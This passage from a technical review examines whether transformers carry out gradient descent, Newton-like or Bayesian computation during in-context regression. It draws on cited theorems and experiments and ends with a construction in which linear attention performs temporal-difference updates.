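where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and no method predicts better on average in this setting. Training therefore pushes the layer towards ridge regression. But the formula requires inverting a matrix, and a layer of linear attention can only multiply and add. One gradient step is as close as it can get.

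Different training data can change the result. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, let the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer then performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$ and so takes steps of different sizes in different directions:

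$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w), \qquad \text{step size in direction } i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs in direction $i$. If there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1, the step sizes with ten examples are about 0.20 and 0.63. As the number of examples grows, they approach 0.25 and 1, the inverses of the variances. The second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller when the prompt is short.

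With step sizes near the inverse variances and many examples, one step gives nearly the least-squares answer. The two algorithms still differ. Training fixes $A$ in the weights, so the step overshoots when a prompt has larger inputs, as with the doubled points earlier.

The form of the targets matters much less. Mahankali and colleagues also considered targets from nonlinear functions, such as a neural network with random weights. If the functions favour no direction over another, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a linear model. A layer can therefore run gradient descent on a linear model even when that model is wrong for the problem, because the layer can't do anything more complicated.

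These theorems locate the lowest point of the training loss and don't prove that training reaches it. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2023) supplied that part for one layer. For deeper networks the results are weaker:

| Result | Inputs | Hidden weights | Network | What the theorem establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahankali and colleagues | Equal variance in all directions | Equal variance | One layer | Every minimum is one plain step |
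| Ahn and colleagues | Any covariance $\Sigma$ | Equal variance | One layer | One preconditioned step is a minimum |
| Ahn and colleagues | Equal variance | Equal variance | Two layers, most weights fixed at zero | Two steps, with a separate step size for each coordinate, are a minimum |
| Ahn and colleagues | Covariance $\Sigma$ | Covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Any number of layers, many weights fixed at zero | Preconditioned steps are a critical point |

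All of these results assume normally distributed data and attention without softmax. The slope of the loss is zero at a critical point, but the point may not be a minimum, so the last row doesn't show that training would end there. But Ahn and colleagues found the predicted structure when they trained three-layer models. The loss at their critical points was close to zero, which suggests that these may be the true minima.

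### Deeper models and GD++

With more layers, trained models usually beat gradient descent with the same number of steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could still describe them if they let each layer change the inputs as well as the targets:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma X X^\top)\,x_j.$$

In this formula, the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, and $\gamma$ is a small number. The researchers called the combined procedure GD++ and showed that a single head of linear attention can carry it out.

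The extra operation makes the variation in the inputs more even across directions. Gradient descent is slow when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, because a step size small enough for the steepest direction hardly moves the estimate in the flattest. If $\lambda$ is the variation in one direction (an eigenvalue of $XX^\top$), the operation turns it into $\lambda(1 - \gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, values of 1 and 4 become 0.81 and 1.44, so the ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.8. Gradient descent converges faster when this ratio, called the condition number, is closer to 1.

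In models that applied the same layer twice, the researchers could read $\gamma$ from the trained weights. It fell from 0.179 with ten examples in the prompt to 0.029 with 100. This agrees with their explanation, since $\lambda$ grows with the number of examples and a large $\gamma$ would then make the condition number worse. The values were slightly smaller than the best ones their analysis predicted.

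For these repeated-layer models, GD++ passed the same tests that plain gradient descent passed for one layer, including the averaging of weights. The evidence is weaker for models with five different layers. To match their outputs, the researchers had to tune a step size and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. Even so, averaging the weights raised the loss for most random starts, and the outputs matched less closely far from the training range. The researchers suspect that their rescaling is too simple for several layers. They may be right, but the match in weights is still unproven.

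Researchers also introduced GD++ only after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, so its fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made in advance. Ahn and colleagues provide some independent support. They removed part of the restriction on the weights and found a critical point that implements GD++ when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The extra operation in GD++ is a crude step towards inverting $XX^\top$, and other researchers interpret the algorithm as a Newton-like method instead of gradient descent.

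Standard transformer components weaken the match with gradient descent. A single layer with one softmax head couldn't reach the loss of a gradient step. Adding a second head closed most of the gap by approximating linear attention. When $a$, the score linear attention would use, is small, the exponential in the softmax is roughly $1 + a$. Subtracting one head from the other cancels the unwanted 1, and the two heads in the trained model did have nearly opposite weights off the diagonal. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector and is used in nearly all language models, also lowered both performance and alignment with gradient descent.

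In a comment on *paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, an Alignment Forum summary of the paper, the first author claimed a mechanistic understanding only of attention-only models on the simple problems in the paper.

### What standard transformers do on regression problems

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used the standard architecture, with softmax attention, layer normalization and multilayer perceptrons. They trained their main model, which had 16 layers, on prompts of 40 examples with eight inputs each. They then compared its predictions with those of five textbook methods: nearest neighbours, one step of gradient descent on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples one at a time, ridge regression and least squares.

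Least squares matched the model's predictions most closely, with a squared difference below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. The other methods were much further off. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the model's predictions matched those of the smallest one, which is also the conventional least-squares solution.

When the researchers added noise to the targets, the best match changed to ridge regression. The best-fitting penalty was always the one that minimises the expected error for that amount of noise. The model therefore behaved like an ideal Bayesian estimator based on the true process that generates the data. This result describes the model's outputs but gives little evidence about the algorithm that produces them.

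The match also depended on the number of layers. One-layer models were closest to gradient descent, though the fit was poor in absolute terms. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. The deep models may still use gradient descent, because the comparison included only versions that take a single step or make a single pass over the examples. Gradient descent that starts from zero and runs to convergence reaches the same smallest solution as least squares, so a deep model that ran an efficient iterative method would also match least squares in this test.

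Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on models for problems with four inputs. The probes could recover the vector $X^\top y$, the sum of each input times its target, from about layer 7, and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Probes did badly on the input layer, and they recovered $X^\top y$ much less well from a control model whose task never required it to learn weights from the prompt. So the trained models seem to compute these quantities in a sensible order, with $X^\top y$ before the weights.

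But this order doesn't distinguish gradient descent from ridge regression or least squares. Gradient descent from zero uses $X^\top y$ in its first step, but the other two methods also use it, and all three are used to find the final weights. The probes that worked best were small neural networks rather than linear probes, so the models encode the quantities in a more complicated form than the known constructions do. The researchers call the probing results preliminary, and they did not swap the quantities between prompts to see whether the output would change accordingly.

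Transformers can be constructed to run other regression algorithms too, so the existence of a construction doesn't favour gradient descent here either. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer can take a gradient step and can also update a ridge-regression solution exactly, one example at a time, though the second construction needs much wider layers. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) builds an approximate least-squares formula out of linear attention. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives an exact one for attention that looks only backwards. The latter paper finds that training uses its construction mainly under special conditions, where the model is trained to output the least-squares estimate with a penalty on the size of its weights. Even then, according to the paper,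 the construction does not fully explain the trained model.

### Predicting the next item in a sequence

In all these experiments, training consisted of regression problems, so it rewarded the network directly for learning from examples. The follow-up paper by von Oswald and colleagues used next-token prediction instead, on sequences of vectors from linear dynamical systems. Each vector $s_{t+1}$ is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus noise:

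$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \text{noise}.$$

Every sequence has a new random $W^*$, which the network must estimate from the part of the sequence it has received. Each pair of neighbouring vectors is a training example, with $s_t$ as the input and $s_{t+1}$ as the target.

As in the earlier result, a single trained layer of linear attention performed one gradient step almost exactly. The researchers could fit its outputs perfectly once they also allowed for a learned starting guess for the matrix.

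Stacked layers no longer carry out ordinary gradient descent when a model predicts every next item, because each position can use only itself and earlier items. In the first construction, with the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the first token draws only on itself, so its target falls from 2 to 1.8, as if the weight were 0.2. The second token draws on both, so its target falls from 4 to 2, as if the weight were 1. The next layer then receives leftovers from two different models. The stacked layers still run, but the researchers expect the result to be slower than ordinary gradient descent.

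They therefore proposed a different algorithm for deep models. Most of the layers transform the inputs, gradually approximating multiplication by the inverse matrix $(SS^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I)^{-1}$, where the columns of $S$ are the earlier vectors and $\lambda$ sets the strength of a ridge penalty. A single gradient step at the end gives the ridge-regression answer. This is still gradient descent in a sense, but nearly all of the computation goes into approximating the inverse.

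The trained deep models had such regular weights that the researchers could replace 3,200 parameters in each head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. But they report that the resulting formula is "difficult to interpret" as optimization, or to connect exactly to the algorithm they had proposed. Even with a nearly complete description of a small network, they could not say that it ran the algorithm they expected.

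They used probes instead. A linear probe for the next vector did better in later layers and with longer contexts, and so did a probe for the inputs multiplied by the inverse matrix. The first result is weak evidence, since any network that computes its prediction gradually would produce it. The second is more specific, because a method such as nearest neighbours doesn't use that quantity, but it doesn't distinguish the proposed algorithm from other ways of solving the same least-squares problem.

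The comparison of outputs is more convincing than usual because the researchers tuned their algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformer. Even so, $k$ steps of the algorithm had nearly the same error as a standard transformer with $k$ attention layers, at every context length they tested. Linear attention could also replace every attention layer after the first in the standard models with little loss, provided the vectors had enough dimensions. It could not replace the first layer as well, which fits that layer's supposed role of copying each vector next to the one that follows.

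These models could also solve ordinary regression problems in the prompt, though they had seen none in training. As examples were added, their error first rose and then fell, as sometimes happens in language models. The rise comes from the copying, which pairs every item with the next. This correctly pairs each input with its target, but it also pairs each target with the unrelated input that follows. Least squares showed the same temporary rise when the researchers gave it the same pairs.

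### When training does not lead to plain gradient descent

Whether a transformer trained on sequences learns to carry out a gradient step depends on the data, even when it has only one layer. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied this mathematically for noiseless sequences, $x_{t+1} = W x_t$. They took $W$ to be diagonal with complex entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates but keeps its size. They analyzed how one layer of linear attention changes when trained with infinitely small steps from a simple diagonal starting point.

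They proved that training converges to one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each sequence satisfies a symmetry condition. Roughly, the average of a product of powers of different coordinates must be zero whenever one of the coordinates appears only to the first power. Independent coordinates with mean zero, such as normally distributed ones, satisfy this condition.

Finding gradient descent is no guarantee of good predictions. If the first vector is normally distributed and the training sequences are long, the trained layer's prediction is on average only one fifth of the correct value, however long the test sequence. The reason is a mismatch in scale. With a long context, the step multiplies the correct value of coordinate $j$ by a fixed number $c$ times the coordinate's squared size. Training sets $c$ to the ratio of the fourth to the sixth moment of the coordinates:

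$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2}.$$

The squared size averages $\sigma^2$, which leaves a factor of $1/5$. One step with a fixed step size can't suit both large and small coordinates. The same algorithm predicts correctly if every sequence instead starts with a single nonzero coordinate of fixed size.

Without the symmetry condition, the result can fail. Zheng and colleagues studied sequences that all start from a vector of ones and proved that training does not end at a plain gradient step. They could restore the gradient step only by blocking all changes to the off-diagonal weights during training. In simulations without this block, the weight matrices became dense but kept a strong diagonal, which they interpret as some form of preconditioned gradient descent. They have not proved this, and their theory covers only one layer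 of linear attention. Text doesn't obviously satisfy their symmetry condition, so even for the simplest architecture, the proof that training finds plain gradient descent does not extend to the kind of data language models train on.

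## Is gradient descent the right name for what these models do?

Plain gradient descent describes a single layer of linear attention well, but deeper models needed an amended version. The standard transformers that Akyürek and colleagues trained made almost the same predictions as least squares. Other researchers describe such models as running a faster iterative method, as doing Bayesian inference, or as containing several mechanisms that form at different times during training. A single network could fit both of the first two descriptions, because Bayesian inference specifies which prediction to make and an iterative method specifies how to calculate it.

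### Newton-like methods and the effect of depth

The least-squares formula needs the inverse of a matrix, $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$. Newton's method approximates this inverse by multiplication and subtraction alone:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

For the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, $S$ is 2.5 and the average of $y_i x_i$ is 5. If Newton's method starts from $M = 0.2$, its first two estimates match those of gradient descent with step size 0.2, but later estimates differ.

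| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 1.99997 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at every step. Newton's method squares the relative error, so it goes from 1/2 to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Gradient descent needs 16 steps to match the accuracy Newton's method reaches in five.

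In *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared trained transformers with gradient descent and Newton's method by reading a prediction off each layer and measuring how fast the error fell with depth. Each middle layer corresponded to about three Newton iterations, while gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match each further layer. The transformers also handled inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, where gradient descent is slow.

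This is good evidence against one plain gradient step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because other methods speed up in the same way. After $k$ gradient steps from zero, the estimate is the average of $y_i x_i$ multiplied by a polynomial in $S$ of degree $k - 1$. Each Newton iteration roughly doubles the degree. But the degree can also grow exponentially with depth in GD++, the amended gradient descent, because each layer turns an eigenvalue into a cubic function of itself. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to find the intermediate matrix inside the network and change it.

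### Bayesian averaging over the training tasks

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution over the tasks it might face. It weights each possible task by how well that task explains the examples, and predicts the weighted average. Suppose that training used only $M$ tasks, with hidden weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the prior contains exactly those tasks, the estimate is

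$$\hat w = \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m w_m, \qquad p_m \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_m^\top x_i)^2\right).$$

If the prior is instead a normal distribution over all possible weights, the same reasoning gives ridge regression.

The two priors can give very different predictions. Take the points $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ again, with a noise variance of 1, and suppose that the only training tasks were $w = 1$ and $w = 4$. The squared errors sum to 5 and 20, so nearly all the weight goes to $w = 1$, and the prediction for an input of 3 is about 3. With a standard normal prior, the estimate of $w$ is $10/6$ and the prediction is 5. The line through the two points gives 6.

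Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran this comparison in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* by training transformers on varying numbers of regression tasks. With few tasks, the models' predictions resembled an average over the training tasks, and the models failed on new ones. Above a threshold number of tasks, their predictions resembled those of ridge regression, and they could solve new tasks.

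The second result is hard to explain with a simple Bayesian account. The training set still had a finite number of tasks, so averaging over them would have given a lower training loss than ridge regression. Yet above the threshold, the models behaved as if their prior were the normal distribution from which the researchers had drawn the tasks, rather than the tasks themselves. Calling a transformer Bayesian is therefore incomplete without specifying its prior. Both formulas describe only the model's predictions, so either is compatible with the model using gradient descent or Newton's method to compute them.

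### Two mechanisms that compete during training

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) showed what happens inside the network on either side of such a threshold, for a simpler task than regression. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Before training, they drew $K$ chains over ten states, each with its own table of transition probabilities. Every training sequence came from one of these chains, and a two-layer transformer was trained to predict each next state.

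The network can generalise by estimating probabilities from the sequence alone, or it can recognise which of the $K$ chains produced the sequence and use a table stored in its weights. Recognition works with shorter sequences but doesn't work for a new chain. Either strategy can use just the frequency of each state, or also use which state follows which. In the sequence A B A B A, for example, A is the most common state, but B has followed A every time.

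Gibson and colleagues wrote down the Bayesian predictor for each of these four strategies. They compared the network's predictions with all four throughout training and found that the order in which the strategies appear depends on $K$.

| Number of chains | Strategies in the order that training produces them |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Counting states; recognising the chain from state counts; recognising it from pairs |
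| About 94 to 7,000 | Counting states; counting pairs; recognising the chain from pairs |
| Above about 7,000 | Counting states; counting pairs |

The researchers extrapolated the upper threshold. They measured how long pair counting lasted before recognition replaced it, and fitted a curve that goes to infinity near 7,000 chains. A different extrapolation, from the share of chains the network had memorised, gave about 5,000.

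To find the mechanisms, the researchers replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Pair counting relies on an induction head, which Anthropic researchers first identified in language models. In the first layer, each position copies the previous state into its own vector. In the second layer, the current position attends to positions whose stored previous state matches the current state, and averages the states at those positions. In the sequence A B A C A, the last A attends to B and C because both follow an A, so the head predicts each with probability one half.

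What this head computes could still be called gradient descent. Suppose we write each state as a one-hot vector and treat each pair of neighbouring states as an input and a target. One gradient step from zero then predicts, up to a constant, how many times each state has followed the current one. The softmax in the induction head divides these counts by the number of matches, which gives frequencies that are also the least-squares answer. So counting, least squares and one gradient step with a step size suited to the prompt are all correct descriptions of the computation.

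No such redescription is available for recognition, which runs on what Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first layer encodes each neighbouring pair of states as a vector $\lambda$, the second attention block averages these vectors over the sequence, and the last multilayer perceptron $\psi$ turns the average and the current state into a prediction:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n, \varphi_n).$$

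The average $\varphi_n$ is a task vector, a compact code for the process behind the sequence. The encoding must be nonlinear, because an average of linear codes would keep the counts of single states but not of pairs.

The researchers found support for this account when they copied the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B into a run on a sequence generated by chain A. The network then predicted according to B's transition table. Linear probes indicated that the vector holds the probabilities of the stored chains, not the transition frequencies in the prompt. In this regime, then, the network looks up a rule it learned in training, and the prompt only determines which one.

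At the lower threshold, whichever mechanism improves first comes to make the predictions, which leaves little training signal for the other. The induction head forms after roughly the same number of training steps however many chains there are, but memorising takes longer with more chains. With 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random start split into two groups. One group formed the induction head early, and the other had not formed it after 50,000 steps. The researchers roughly doubled the threshold by slowing the growth of the induction head, and raised it about tenfold by giving the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorising.

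The model's capacity seems to set the upper threshold. In a reduced model with only the parts needed for recognition, the number of chains at which memorising stopped helping grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector. Removing one hidden layer from the final perceptron cut that number by a factor of ten.

The reduced model can't form an induction head. But when it was trained on enough varied chains and had a task vector of about 100 numbers, one for each entry in the transition table, it predicted new chains about as well as pair counting does. Two different mechanisms can therefore implement the same Bayesian predictor, so matching outputs don't show which mechanism a model uses.

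These experiments used a two-layer network and ten states, so the thresholds don't carry over to regression, let alone language. The dependence on training time is more likely to matter elsewhere. Between the two thresholds, the same network with the same data switches from one algorithm to another during training, so there may be no single algorithm that transformers learn, even for a fixed task.

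### What should happen when the numbers get larger?

Rescaling the numbers in a prompt is a simple way to tell the candidate algorithms apart. If all the targets double, the rule has doubled, so the prediction should double too. If the inputs double and the rule stays the same, the correct estimate of the rule does not change.

| Method | Targets double | Inputs double, same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Correct | Correct |
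| One gradient step from zero, fixed step size | Prediction doubles, as it should | Four times too large, if it was right before |
| Newton's method, fixed starting value | Prediction doubles, as it should | Correct after enough steps, unless the starting value is now too large |
| Average over stored training tasks | Wrong, unless the doubled rule is among them | Correct if the rule is among them |

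If a transformer fails on larger inputs, that counts against least squares but not against gradient descent with a fixed step size. A failure on larger targets counts against gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton's method, least squares and ridge regression with a fixed penalty, because all of them give predictions exactly proportional to the targets.

*Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that training one layer of linear attention with infinitely small steps, from a suitable starting point, reaches the lowest possible loss. The trained layer then takes the preconditioned gradient step that Ahn and colleagues derived, with the matrix $A$ fixed in the weights. This step works for hidden weights of any size, and in long prompts with noisy or nonlinear targets it leads to the best linear prediction. But if every input in the prompt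 grows by a factor $c$, the prediction is too large by a factor of $c^2$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the layer doesn't run least squares, although the two may look similar on familiar prompts.

The trained weights also depend on the length of the training prompts, through $A$. With 20-dimensional inputs of variance 1 in every direction and training prompts of 40 examples, the step size in every direction is $1/(1 + 21/40)$, or about 0.66. A step size below 1 makes sense for short prompts, where the average of $y_i x_i$ is unreliable. But the layer uses the same step size on very long test prompts, so it predicts about 66% of the correct value.

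Training on varied inputs does not fix this. Zhang and colleagues drew a new variance for each direction in every training prompt, from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The trained layer still has a single fixed matrix. With long prompts, the layer multiplies the correct contribution of a direction with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/3$, so it is right only when the variance is 3. Even when the test prompts come from the training distribution, the layer predicts a third of the correct value on average.

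Larger networks did better. The researchers trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, on problems with 20 inputs. A model trained on inputs with equal variances also handled inputs with varied variances, but failed when those inputs were also made two or three times as large, which multiplies the variances by four or nine. Training on varied variances helped, but the model still fell short of least squares at the largest scale. The error also jumped when a test prompt was longer than any in training, whereas more noise-free examples should never hurt least squares. The researchers suspect the cause is the code that marks each token's position, because training never adjusts it for positions that don't occur in the training prompts.

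Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) ran the more damaging test in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, using standard 12-layer transformers. Each prompt held up to 40 noise-free points on a polynomial of known degree, from 1 to 6. In training, the inputs and the polynomial's coefficients lay between $-1$ and 1. At test time the researchers widened the range of the coefficients but not of the inputs, allowing larger target values. Two noise-free points determine a straight line, so least squares still recovers it exactly at any scale.

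For straight lines, the mean squared errors were:

| Largest coefficient | Transformer | Transformer, relative to always answering zero | Ridge regression with a polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.000009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.0002 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 0.37 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 0.65 | 0.0023 |

Naim and colleagues call this a cliff. The relative error does grow about a thousandfold when the range doubles, but it is still only 2% at that point, and performance declines more gradually after that. The other degrees gave similar curves. In a more direct test, the researchers multiplied all the targets in a prompt by the same factor, and the predictions grew much more slowly than the targets.

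Part of the cause is that most transformers apply layer normalization just before the output, which limits the length of the final vector whatever the prompt contains. Naim and colleagues prove that the prediction then has a fixed maximum size. Such a network can't fit a straight line over all inputs, since the line eventually exceeds that maximum.

The network's errors on large coefficients can't come mainly from the final normalization clipping a correctly computed value. A model trained without that normalization was as accurate as the original on familiar prompts, with an error of 0.000004, and no better on large coefficients, with an error of 36 at the widest range.

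The other cause they suspect is softmax attention, which exaggerates differences between scores. If the highest-scoring of 40 positions leads all others by 5, it gets at least 79% of the attention. When the researchers moved the test input far outside the training range, the first layer's attention narrowed to the equivalent of about 1.8 tokens. A network that uses about two tokens can hardly combine 40 examples. But this measurement comes from a test with larger inputs, not larger coefficients, and flattening the attention did not help, either in a trained model or during training. Models with linear attention also failed in a similar way. The experiments therefore don't establish that the narrowing causes the failure.

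More training data of the same kind made no difference either. Widening the training range to between $-5$ and 5 kept the error at or below 0.05 for coefficients up to 6, but the error rose again beyond that. A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also did badly on inputs between $-1$ and 0, even though these are no larger in magnitude.

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, where transformers also failed on prompts unlike those in training. They examined the spectrum of the residual stream, the main directions in which its vectors vary. Familiar prompts tended to share the same top two directions, while unfamiliar ones did not, and this signature correlated with low error. The correlation doesn't show that losing the signature causes the failure, but it suggests that the computation depends on the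 kind of data seen in training, which would be strange for a general least-squares routine.

The single linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues studied kept matching gradient descent when the hidden weights grew, because the output of linear attention scales in proportion to the targets by construction. Standard transformers don't guarantee this scaling, and the ones Naim and colleagues tested did not learn it.

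### Should a good learner depend on its training distribution?

A Bayesian would object that the scaling tests set the wrong standard, because the best prediction depends on the prior. A model trained only on coefficients between $-1$ and 1 should treat a coefficient of 10 as impossible. Under that prior, a prompt with such a coefficient has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't define an answer. On this view, Naim and colleagues have shown that transformers aren't universal regression routines, but proponents of the Bayesian account never claimed they were.

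Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, turn this view into a theorem about which shifts a transformer should survive. They treat the trained transformer as an approximation to the posterior mean, the average prediction of the Bayesian learner. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of training tasks, $\mu$ the distribution of test tasks, and $R$ the largest possible size of the true function. Then the transformer's extra error on the test tasks, beyond unavoidable noise, is at most

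$$4R\sqrt{\left(\chi^2(\mu, \pi) + 1\right)\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[(\text{posterior mean} - \text{truth})^2\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is how far the transformer falls short of the posterior mean on the training distribution, and $\chi^2$ measures how much more common some tasks are at test time than in training. The shift appears only in the first term. A large enough transformer with enough training data makes $\mathcal{E}$ arbitrarily small, and the effect of the shift then disappears.

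The theorem requires $\chi^2$ to be finite. Suppose one coefficient is uniform between $-1$ and 1 in training. If it is uniform between $-0.5$ and 0.5 at test time, $\chi^2$ is 1 and the theorem applies. If it is uniform between $-2$ and 2, some test tasks could not have appeared in training, so $\chi^2$ is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The collapse on large coefficients is therefore consistent with the theorem. Ma and colleagues list tasks outside the training range among the cases where further training may help.

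The transformer also provably adapts to a task's difficulty without receiving it as input. For a function of $d$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, the error falls with the number of examples $n$ at the rate $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}$, so smoother functions need fewer examples. No method could achieve a faster rate, even given the test distribution. In a simulation with a 24-layer transformer and prompts of 30 examples, the error was lower for smoother functions and changed little when the test tasks shifted.

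The theorem doesn't establish everything the Bayesian reading needs. It describes the best transformer of a given size for the training data, but doesn't show that gradient descent finds it. It also doesn't restrict how the network calculates the posterior mean. The defence doesn't help with the single layer that Zhang and colleagues trained on varied inputs, which failed on prompts from its own training distribution because one fixed matrix can't express the Bayesian answer. Bayes' rule alone also doesn't explain the thresholds in the number of tasks, since they depend on how long training lasts and how much a network can store.

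### Which descriptions remain possible

The verdict depends on the network and on the range of prompts.

| Description | One layer of linear attention | Deep standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One plain gradient step per layer | Fits if the inputs vary equally in all directions | Excluded by how fast the error falls with depth |
| Preconditioned or Newton-like steps | One preconditioned step fits | Possible on familiar prompts |
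| Least squares at any scale | Excluded by larger inputs | Excluded by larger targets |
| Bayesian prediction | Only an approximation | Fits many results inside the training range, with a prior that depends on the number of tasks |

The Bayesian and Newton-like descriptions of the deep models are compatible. When the tasks are varied and their weights are normally distributed, the Bayesian answer is ridge regression, which a Newton-like method can compute. When there are few tasks, the Bayesian description can still hold, but the Newton-like one becomes implausible because a network can recognise a stored task without solving a regression problem.

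"Gradient descent" is an accurate name for what the single linear layer does, but it is misleading for the standard transformers in these experiments, because it implies a procedure that works the same way on targets of any size, and theirs doesn't. A more cautious description is that these transformers approximate the Bayesian prediction for tasks like those in training, using steps that researchers have only partly identified.

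## Can a transformer carry out temporal-difference learning, and does training lead to it?

Small transformers can carry out temporal-difference (TD) learning, and training on varied tasks can teach them to do it. As with gradient descent, the best evidence comes from transformers with linear attention. Researchers have constructed weights that make each layer perform one TD update, and training produces nearly the same weights. The proofs about training are weaker than those for one-layer regression, and the evidence for softmax attention is less complete.

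Most of this work concerns policy evaluation. The network estimates how much reward will follow from a given state when an agent follows a fixed policy, but it doesn't choose the agent's actions.

### How one layer performs one TD update

Wang and colleagues gave each transition its own token. If the agent moves from state $S_{i-1}$ to state $S_i$ and receives reward $R_i$, the token holds the features $\phi_{i-1}$ of the old state, the discounted features $\gamma\phi_i$ of the new state, and the reward. The last token, the query, holds the features of the state whose value the network must estimate, followed by zeros. With the tokens as columns, the prompt is the matrix

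$$Z_0 = \begin{pmatrix} \phi_0 & \cdots & \phi_{n-1} & \phi_{\text{query}} \\ \gamma\phi_1 & \cdots & \gamma\phi_n & 0 \\ R_1 & \cdots & R_n & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each layer of linear attention computes

$$Z \leftarrow Z + \frac{1}{n}\,P Z M\,(Z^\top Q Z), \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} -C^\top & C^\top & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

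Here $P$ combines the value and output matrices of the attention block, and $Q$ combines the key and query matrices. The fixed mask $M$ prevents the query from being used as a key or value, as the regression construction also requires. $C$ can be any square matrix, and $C = \alpha I$ gives TD with step size $\alpha$.

The matrix $P$ allows the layer to change only the bottom row. If $y_j$ is the bottom entry of token $j$, multiplying out the formula gives

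$$y_j \leftarrow y_j + \Delta w^\top(\gamma\phi_j - \phi_{j-1}), \qquad \Delta w = \frac{1}{n}\,C\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\phi_{i-1}.$$

At the start, $y_j$ is the reward $R_j$, which is the TD error when all value estimates are zero. If the value weights change by $\Delta w$, the TD error changes by exactly $\Delta w^\top(\gamma\phi_j - \phi_{j-1})$, so the bottom entry always holds the current TD error. $\Delta w$ is the TD update averaged over all transitions in the prompt. The query has zeros in place of next-state features, so its bottom entry becomes $-w^\top\phi_{\text{query}}$, the negative of the estimated value.

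This is the regression construction with TD errors in place of residuals, and again no token stores $w$ itself. The algorithm is a batch version of TD. Ordinary TD updates its estimates after every transition, whereas every layer here uses the same full set of transitions at once.

### A worked example, and why one layer is not enough

Suppose state A leads to state B with reward 0, B leads to the end with reward 1, and the discount is 0.9. Each state has its own feature, so $w$ holds one value per state, and the end has no features. The prompt contains two transitions, so $C = 2I$ cancels the factor $1/n$ and gives an effective step size of 1.

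| | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to end | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Layer 1 computes a value of 1 for B. A gets a value only in layer 2, and that value comes from the estimate for B, since the move out of A earned no reward. This is bootstrapping, and it needs at least two layers. On longer chains, information about a reward moves back one transition per layer. If a long chain gives a reward of 1 at every step, an early state has a value of about 10, but three such layers include only the next three rewards and give 2.71.

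With a single layer, the value weights are

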